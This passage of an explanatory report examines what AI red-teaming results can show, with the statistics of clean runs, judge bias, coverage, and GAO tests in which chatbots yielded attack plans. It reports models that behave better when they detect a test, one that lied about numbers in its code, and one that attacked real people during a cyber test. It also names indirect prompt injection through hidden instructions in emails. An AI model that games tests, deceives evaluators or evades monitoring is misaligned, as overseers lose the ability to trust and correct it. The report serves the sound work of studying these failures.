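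Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. A large study tested 17 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and gave each one about 50 attempts at each request. As a baseline, it also made each request once in plain words, and 31% of these succeeded on the model Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times, with settings that made the responses more random, and 83% succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, but most were below 60%. A jailbreak that scored 55% would therefore rank above plain requests in the original study but below them when both had 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge to score the responses, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 31% and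 83%.

The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must accurately estimate what it is supposed to measure. A rate can be inaccurate because of the requests used. The same study of jailbreaks reported a success rate above 80% against two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policies restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in this category and judged that complying would clearly break the policy for only one. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable, so the high rate is poor evidence that the models often broke the policy.

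The judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, systems A and B each fail in 50% of attempts, and a judge scores 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the judge's scores give a failure rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures imply that it catches 76% of A's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of A's safe responses, while for B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. If B's real failure rate fell to 45%, B would be safer than A, but the same judge would still give it a higher failure rate, 57%.

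There is some evidence that this happens in practice. One group of researchers found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, and that this rarely happened with other models. Testers could check for the problem by having people score a sample of responses from each system, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that testers rarely report doing this.

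### Trackers and indexes

Public rankings of AI safety must meet the same conditions. Gray Swan ran its chemical weapons test on 54 models and defines the success rate as the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, which removes the most obvious source of unfair comparisons. But its attacks come from its public contests, and an attack developed against one model may work less well on another. A model could therefore score better partly because fewer people had practised on it.

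*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. This prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. But it also means that a lower score may come from excessive caution, so the index can't be read as a ranking of how often models do something dangerous.

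Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety classifiers. The company wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and someone who downloads a model can choose not to add filters. This approach is sensible for comparing how easily the products could be misused, but it is unfair to the open models if the question is which developer better trained its model to refuse.

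The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and most privacy questions, because the right response to them depends more on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis is open about this and plans to add more areas. But a parent who sees a high "safety" score may not realise that it doesn't measure whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

### From a bad output to real harm

A harmful output does not necessarily lead to harm. GAO did more than most red teams to investigate the connection, by checking the chatbots' information against the real world. According to Mascaro, its investigators found that one plan put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged all four sets of information good enough to plan and carry out an attack.

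What the chatbots added is less clear. According to the web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, they could make an attack easier for someone with little patience or expertise. But the investigators used a chatbot in all four tests, so the tests alone can't show how long the same people would have taken with a search engine. A trial that randomly assigned people to plan with or without a chatbot would be better evidence.

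The risk also depends on whether anyone would use the plans. ABC News mentioned that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings. This is evidence that some attackers use chatbots, though it doesn't show that they would have failed without that help.

### How the news described the tests

GAO's wording varied, and so did the wording of the news stories. The technology site Nextgov told its mostly government readers that the guardrails had failed, in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Scripps News used a more general headline, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, made the strongest claim, in a statement that Mascaro quoted.

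| Source | Wording | Do the four tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, report | "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" | Yes |
| GAO, web summary | "verified, feasible attacks" | Partly. GAO verified much of the information, but nobody carried out an attack |
| Dille | Guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing plans | Yes, for these tests |
| Gliha and Freeman | "Generative AI can plan attacks" | For these four chatbots, with investigators directing them |
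| Hassan | Without action by Congress, a major attack using AI is a question of "when — not if" | No. This is a prediction about harm, and it needs other evidence |

Some of the disagreement was about the word "failed". The Stochastic Parrot found that 11 outlets differed over whether to lead with the safeguards being triggered or with the investigators getting past them. GAO's report describes both. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for it, said that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". Readers who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether the safeguards failed, because the answer depends on what a safeguard is for. If it is meant to recognise a dangerous request, these ones worked at first, but if it is meant to keep dangerous help from someone who persists, they did not.

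The omissions probably matter more. Mascaro's story included the mistakes in the plans and the companies' replies, but not that GAO had tested each chatbot once, which ABC News did include. GAO itself went beyond the tests when it concluded that misuse of AI is a "growing risk". The risk may be growing, but one round of tests in one spring can't show a change over time.

### Two misreadings of one failure

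Every AI system would count as unsafe if one failure were enough to prove it, as some readers will assume. An earlier GAO note reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others had found that no AI system can be fully secured. The GAO tests also don't show that a chatbot that helped with one scenario would have helped with the other, because GAO didn't test any chatbot on both. And since GAO concealed which chatbot gave which result, nobody can use the tests to tell whether Claude or Grok is safer.

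A reader can still object to any use of a system because of a single failure, like the official in the invented interview who thought one bad answer to a child was too many. The reader has a misconception only if they also believe the failure proves that the system fails often or that the rest of it is equally weak.

Dismissing a failure as an anecdote is the opposite mistake, because one counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that its safeguards stop people from getting a certain kind of help. The companies' replies could encourage this mistake, since OpenAI's three responses out of 325 sound negligible and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anecdotes are poor evidence about what usually happens, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and they can reuse whatever works.

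GAO's results are also stronger than "one test each" suggests. If an effort of this kind succeeded only half the time, all four would succeed one time in 16. Treating the tests as independent overstates the evidence, since the same agency ran them all and its investigators may have improved with practice. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that professional investigators with a day or two could usually get past a leading chatbot's safeguards in the spring of 2026. Google's reply is a good reason to repeat the tests on newer models, but it is not evidence that those models would pass.

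## What it means when testers find nothing

The invented report on the chat model also describes a category of harm in which 520 prompts drew no harmful output. Two readings of this result are wrong. The parent in the invented interview took it to mean that "that side of it is safe". A more suspicious reader might say it means nothing, because the testers could have missed the prompts that work. Which reading is further from the truth depends mostly on how rare a failure has to be before people can accept it.

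### Two opposite beliefs

Specialists often warn against the parent's belief. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a summary of a workshop that Georgetown University's CSET held with people from universities, government and industry, says people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that risks may not be low even if nobody has identified any, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

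*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much testers can miss. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a certain type. When other researchers ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model already had the ability, but the first testers had failed to bring it out.

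A clean result still has some value. A system that fails on one prompt in ten has practically no chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, so a clean result on that many all but rules out such a high failure rate. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that failing to elicit a capability is not strong evidence on its own that the system lacks it.

### What 520 clean prompts rule out

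If the prompts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of drawing a harmful output, the chance that *n* in a row draw none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The official in the invented interview thought the system must fail less than once in 520 prompts, or 0.19%, which is a third of the bound.

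The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58%. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

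The bound is easy to misread. A system with a failure rate above 0.57% would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, but that does not make it 95% likely that this system's rate is below 0.57%. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem in drug safety, where using the bound to assign a frequency to an unobserved side effect can make it look more common than it is.

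The bound also depends on the testers noticing every failure. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, researchers who see no side effects should ask how thoroughly they looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the judge of the 520 answers caught only half of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the true rate would double to about 1.1%.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

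Readers need a likelihood ratio, not an upper bound, to work out how much more confident they should be that the system is safe. The ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result should change nobody's mind. The further the ratio is below 1, the more strongly the result favours safety. Readers can update their odds that the system is unsafe by multiplying them by the ratio.

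Kaur (2026), a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, applies this to clean results in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. The unsafe system has a 0.54% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and the acceptable one has a 7.4% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. After a clean result, someone who started with even odds should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%.

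If the unsafe rate is instead 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, a ratio of 0.77. The same person should then lower their probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to only about 44%, because most systems of either kind would pass a test with the same number of prompts.

The table extends this to other rates and adds a test with exactly one failure. Each row compares the unsafe rate with half that rate, assuming 520 independent prompts and a reader who initially gives each rate a 50% chance of being the true one.

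| Unsafe rate | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Chance that it is unsafe, after a clean result | Chance that it is unsafe, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 66% |

Even a test with one failure in 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, and one that fails half as often should produce two or three. A single failure is fewer than either, but it is more likely at the lower rate.

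A single failure counts against the system only when the unsafe rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 41%, and a single failure raises it to 59%. The clean result is the stronger evidence only when the unsafe rate is higher than this. The rate at which the two carry equal weight is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts would lower it to about 0.13 in 1,000.

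These results partly reflect the choice of comparison, because it is hard to tell a rate from half that rate. But when failures are rare, a clean result is weak evidence even with an easier comparison. If the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate were a system that never failed, 520 clean prompts would still leave a 37% chance that the rate was 0.1%. A single confirmed failure would rule out the system that never fails. Kaur adds that when failures are rare, a clean run is almost no evidence about whether a system can produce a harmful output at all.

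More prompts help, but the number needed rises quickly as the unsafe rate falls. To cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of ten, testers need 458 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. Even with that many, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur does not say which kinds of harm are that rare, since the true rates of dangers such as help with biological weapons are largely unmeasured.

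### Unsafe systems that pass and passing systems that are unsafe

Kaur uses "false-certification probability" to mean the chance that an unsafe system gets a clean result. It is 59% for a system that fails on 0.1% of prompts and is tested with 520. A journalist could easily misreport this as "59% of models that pass are unsafe", which is a different claim and usually false.

If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, failing 0.1% of the time, and the other 900 fail half as often, about 59 of the unsafe systems and 694 of the others would pass. Only 8% of the passing systems would then be unsafe. If 900 of the 1,000 were unsafe instead, 87% of the systems that passed the same test would be unsafe.

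The starting estimate therefore has to come from outside the test. A regulator who has seen many similar systems fail and a developer who has spent a year strengthening this one may reach different conclusions from the same clean result, without either making a mistake. An interviewer checking whether the two have understood the test should ask how much the result changed their minds, as well as what they now believe.

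### What counts as one trial

All the calculations so far treat the 520 prompts as independent trials. This is roughly right for a fixed list, although lists often contain many versions of the same request. It is wrong for skilled testers who adapt as they go. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would have to start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and carry nothing over from the first.

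The invented report doesn't specify whether the 520 prompts came from a list or from the twelve testers' conversations, and the upper bound depends heavily on which.

| What counts as a trial | Clean trials | What the 95% upper bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt from a fixed list | 520 | Up to 0.57% of such prompts draw a harmful output |
| One tester's whole effort | 12 | Up to 22% of such testers succeed |
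| The whole two-week exercise | 1 | Up to 95% of such exercises succeed |

The middle row applies only if the testers worked separately and all twelve tried this category. If they shared what they learned, as good red teams normally do, the last row is closer to the truth, and its bound is useless.

But a single skilled campaign can be good evidence. The upper bound doesn't account for the testers' skill, while a likelihood ratio can. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11, so someone who thought the system was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that to 10%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to give equally strong evidence if unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

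The campaign is informative because it breaks unsafe systems much more often than acceptable ones. A second campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones has the same success rate against unsafe systems, but if it finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Finding nothing in five independent campaigns of this second kind would still be slightly weaker evidence that the system is acceptable than finding nothing in one of the first kind. Kaur made up these percentages to show how the calculation works.

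### Checking that the testers could have found it

Measuring how often testers break an unsafe system requires a positive control, which is a system known to have the flaw. If testers break the control in nine out of ten independent campaigns, their failure to break a new system is some evidence that it lacks the flaw. If they break the control in only one out of ten, they would probably have found nothing in the new system even if it had the flaw. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls, but that almost none report how often their testers break them.

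CSET similarly suggests including an unguarded version of the model in every test of safeguards. This would show whether the model can produce the harmful material and whether the testers recognise it, but not whether they can get past safeguards, since the unguarded version has none. A copy with a deliberately planted weakness would be a better control for that. Testers also need to know how often they "break" an acceptable system, which Kaur admits is harder to measure because somebody first has to establish that a system is acceptable.

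Few published tests have any control. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) came close to including one in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. To test the search, they applied it to GPT-5.1, which had used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The search would have caught this before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

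The people or programs that score the answers also need checking. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the pattern-matching scorers in most red-teaming tools wrongly flag about 30% of harmless answers. At that rate, 520 harmless answers would produce about 156 false alarms, and testers could report a clean result only if people had reviewed and dismissed them all.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety work (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). An automated judge flagged a small share of the conversations. Staff read a sample of these and decided that all of them were false alarms, mostly cases in which the model had made a poor choice for a sensible reason. They may well have been right, but they also reported trouble tuning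 the judge because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on.

Reviewers can dismiss real failures in the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. The model appeared to cheat so rarely that peralice at first took the few flagged cases for scoring bugs, then looked more closely and found that the model had lied about the numbers in its code.

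### Can anyone calculate how much assurance a test gives?

Kaur thinks the boundary between what a test does and doesn't support is "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment". A year earlier, CSET had concluded that current red teaming of language models can't give concrete assurances or "any quantifiable results" about risk. It would treat the results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions.

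Kaur and CSET are partly talking about different exercises. Most of Kaur's calculations concern fixed lists such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, while CSET is describing people who try one strategy after another. Chouldechova and colleagues connect the two by arguing that red-team results can count as measurements if the testers first state a probabilistic threat model, meaning which attacks they are sampling from and how likely each one is. Testers can do this easily when they draw prompts at random from a defined set, but usually can't when they improvise for two weeks.

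Kaur's numbers apply if all of the following are true:

- The trials are independent, or somebody has corrected for the fact that they are not.
- The prompts resemble the use or the attacks that people are worried about.
- The scorer catches the failures.
- Somebody has said what failure rate would be unacceptable, and has run enough trials to detect it.
- The system behaves in the test as it would in use.

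If any of these is false, the number describes the test and may be a poor guide to the system in use. Kaur accepts this for unrepresentative prompts, writing that a clean benchmark puts no upper limit on harm in use without some assumption linking the test to real use. Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and no information on how strongly related the trials were. So CSET seems right about most published red-team results, though Kaur also seems right that testers could do better.

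Williams and colleagues have shown that testers can report a clean result with a stated detection limit, which is much more useful than "no issues found". For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and a later search of real conversations found none. Across several models, their predicted rates for known kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, though the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

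Their study also suggests that Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials is too strict, at least for a large company, since it covered about 1.3 million conversations. But even a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Because these were ordinary conversations rather than attacks, the study supports Kaur's position for failures in everyday use, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance that a determined attacker will succeed.

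### When the model recognises the test

The last assumption on the list is becoming harder to defend. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about being tested during a test, or behave differently if it does.

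There is some evidence that at least one recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But an effect as large as Fable 5.2's would matter a great deal, because it would make testers much more likely to miss the cheating. The chance of seeing no cheating in ten independent runs is less than 2% for a model that cheats 34% of the time, and 48% for one that cheats 7% of the time.

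More testing can't fully make up for this. Suppose Kaur's good campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, but half of the unsafe systems would recognise it as a test and behave like acceptable ones. A clean result would then lower the chance that a system is unsafe from 50% to 36%, instead of to 10%. Repeating the campaign would never bring it below 33%, because the systems that recognise the test would behave like acceptable ones every time. A positive control might not reveal the problem either. If the control doesn't recognise the test and the new system does, the testers will overestimate their chance of breaking the new system.

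Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test. This may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, judging by the institute's tests of models before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, testers who find no mention of a test will have less reason to believe that the model didn't notice it.

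How much this matters depends on what the red team is looking for. When testers play criminals who want help with a weapon, a model may well recognise an attack, but a real criminal's prompts would look much the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about attempts to get past Beam's safeguards. Beam's developers expected the model to mention such attempts and thought that doing so might even help it resist them. The problem is more serious when testers want to know what a model will do unprompted, such as cheat or sabotage its user's work, since it might behave well only because it suspects someone is watching.

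Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working environment of a real coding assistant so closely that models could hardly tell the simulation from real use on ordinary tasks. On the sabotage tasks the models still could, often because the situation was so sensitive. More realistic surroundings can't remove that clue, because a test of high-stakes behaviour has to put the model in a high-stakes situation. The institute therefore called its clean result "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage, and added that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* similarly argues that searching for bad behaviour is likely to be useful, but unlikely to show clearly that a model isn't deliberately working against its developers' safety measures.

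Readers could better allow for a model's recognition that it is being tested if companies measured the effect on its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critic writing as cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic scored 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. But cheema found little in the system card about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Companies could measure this by giving a model pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing, one worded like a test and the other like ordinary use, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends. In its experiments on open models, the effect varied with the type of clue and with the judge, so a single figure would not be enough.

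Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

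## What "coverage" can mean

The parent in the invented interview thought that twelve people working for two weeks would "have tried pretty much everything". Whether that is true depends on what "everything" includes. Coverage is the part that a test sampled from a stated space of harms, users, attacks, system components and conditions, so the same test can cover most of one space and almost none of another.

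What "coverage" means depends a lot on who draws up the list of categories. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts 510 harmful requests into seven subject areas, including copyright. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) sorts 100 into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. A team could try every category on either list and report "100% coverage" without sending a single prompt in Spanish.

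A useful description of the space needs at least seven dimensions: kinds of harm, users and languages, attack methods, length of conversation, tools and connected software, the model or the whole product, and version and date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that what a red team finds and which risks it covers can depend significantly on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make, and whether the model has tools. The studies cited in the report support some of these claims better than others.

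### Harms, users and languages

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared the subjects of conversations from three red-team exercises: their own at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's with crowdworkers, and a public one at DEF CON. They also included real conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. A program sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named each group. Five of the groups show how little the exercises overlapped.

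| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The last two subjects made up 44% of the flagged conversations, and the red teams hardly tested them. This was partly by design, because a red team looking for hate speech has no reason to imitate someone annoyed by bad advice. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, which many real users can do. Although all three exercises were large, together they did not cover ordinary use.

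STAR's focus on bias came from its instructions. A program gave each tester a rule to make the model break, a level of aggression, a type of use to imitate and sometimes a demographic group to target. The instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON were more open, yet the conversations still clustered in areas that the organisers had not described as their main targets. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones. Adding testers may not broaden coverage either, because they may all exploit the same weakness.

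The evidence on team composition is more mixed. People judging conversations about their own demographic group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference could have been due to chance. Testers who belonged to the group they were targeting were also no better at making the model fail. The study therefore shows that the choice of people can affect what is judged a failure, but not that it affects which failures testers can produce. Better evidence for that second effect comes from a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, who found that subject experts prioritised different risks from other teams and explored them in more detail.

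All of STAR's attacks were in English.

### Attack methods and length of conversation

Bengio and colleagues cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) on the effect of repeated attacks. In that study, experienced red teamers attacked four defences through an ordinary chat window, using 240 harmful requests. Up to three people attempted each request, each spending at most 30 minutes on it. Against three of the defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined. Against the fourth, CYGNET, they succeeded on 70% of the requests, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks.

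About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one message. But the study can't show how much the length mattered, because it compared people, who held conversations, with programs that mostly sent single messages. Any difference in their results may be due to people being more inventive.

The defences are now old, so the change in their ranking matters more than the rates. CYGNET did better than one of the other defences against automated attacks but worse against human attackers. A test that covered only automated attacks would have favoured CYGNET, even though people found it easier to break.

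### Tools and the rest of the product

Bengio and colleagues cite *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* on access to tools, but both are collections of requests in text and images. Newer studies that compare the same models with and without tools are better evidence.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared how often models that can handle images failed to refuse harmful requests with and without tools. The failure rate was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a test with 2,304 prompts, models sometimes refused a request in chat but took the unsafe action when they could use a tool. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests they refused in chat.

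*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving a model a tool changes what it refuses, and that much of the change appears as soon as the tool is available, before anyone tells the model to act. A chat-only test of a model therefore may not cover a product that uses the same model and can send emails.

How a company connects the parts also matters. At DEF CON in August 2024, participants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers discovered during the event that they had set up the filter more permissively than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction.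 Someone who had tested OLMo and WildGuard separately could have missed this weakness.

Prompts also can't test everything around the model. CSET (2024) reported that most people at the conference used "AI red teaming" to mean testing with prompts. Attacks on the surrounding software need different skills and test environments, and CSET argues that neither kind of testing can replace the other. A chatbot that refused every harmful request could still expose its users' conversations through a badly secured database.

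### Version and date

Test results may stop applying when a system changes, though some readers will assume that once testers have covered something, it stays covered. The tool studies suggest that if a company adds a web browser to a chatbot, the model may refuse less often even though nobody has retrained it. McGregor and colleagues warn that even subtle changes in how a system's parts are connected can take it outside safe limits. If the company replaces the model itself, tests of the old version are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

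After an update, a company can rerun the old prompts to see whether the results still hold. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't cover features newer than the prompts.

### What the format of an exercise leaves out

The public events at DEF CON show how the rules of an exercise determine what people test. According to CSET, participants in 2023 searched for single prompts that would draw unwanted answers from several models. In 2024, participants tested one model, and a flaw meant behaviour that significantly violated its published documentation. They also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The 2023 format was better for finding isolated failures in many models, and the 2024 format was better for finding systematic failures in one.

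In 2024, 495 participants filed 200 reports over two days. McGregor and colleagues write that most reports were about getting past the safeguards, as one might expect from an audience of hackers. Payment also affected what participants submitted. During the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure, and received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them that evening. Most participants entered their prompts on a web page, and their tools were poorly suited to large automated searches.

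OLMo's documentation seemed to say that the model was suitable for giving legal advice. One participant with a background in policy research showed that it readily gave such advice and was sometimes wrong, and the organisers changed the documentation. This was a realistic harm, because lawyers had already submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. But the total of 495 participants is a poor guide to how well the event covered this harm.

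Researchers can rerun a simulation with different rules, which they can't do with a live event like DEF CON. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the written instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

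More specific instructions sometimes made a model look safer. An attacker whose instructions named only "physical harm" succeeded against the model GLM-5.2 in 13.9% of attempts. When the instructions asked for the steps to make the poison ricin, the attacker succeeded in 5.3%, probably because the model has stronger safeguards against such an obvious danger. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7% without). These two comparisons are less certain, because the examples and definitions came from particular exercises whose instructions also differed in other ways.

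Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", which seems right. They also conclude that instructions affect the results nearly as much as the choice of model. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31. This is less surprising than it sounds, because most people would expect a model to be weaker against some harms than others. The study used an AI attacker throughout, so human testers might respond differently to the same instructions.

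### Why many prompts can cover little

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a document. The total is less exhaustive than it sounds because the attempts were divided among 13 models and 41 scenarios. If they were spread evenly, each model faced about 510 in each scenario. Every attempt was the same general kind of attack, so the competition provides good evidence about hidden instructions, which worked at least sometimes against every model, but no evidence about medical advice or hate speech.

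Prompts can also repeat one another. Chao and colleagues note that many existing sets of harmful requests contain duplicates. Others contain families of prompts built from the same template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will often refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics to estimate how many independent prompts such a set is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

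Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the average size of a family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If *ρ* is 0, the prompts are unrelated and the set counts as *n* independent prompts. If *ρ* is 1, every member of a family gives the same result, so each family counts as only one prompt.

If the 520 prompts in the invented statement came in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as 520 / 1.9, or about 274, independent prompts. Even this weak correlation would roughly halve the effective number of prompts. With families of 25, that number would fall to about 153. Kaur calls this calculation a first-order approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for calculating an upper bound on the failure rate.

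Companies rarely publish the information readers need for this calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude 2, which gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Depending on how strongly answers to the same prompt were correlated, these were equivalent to anywhere from 328 to 1,640 independent answers.

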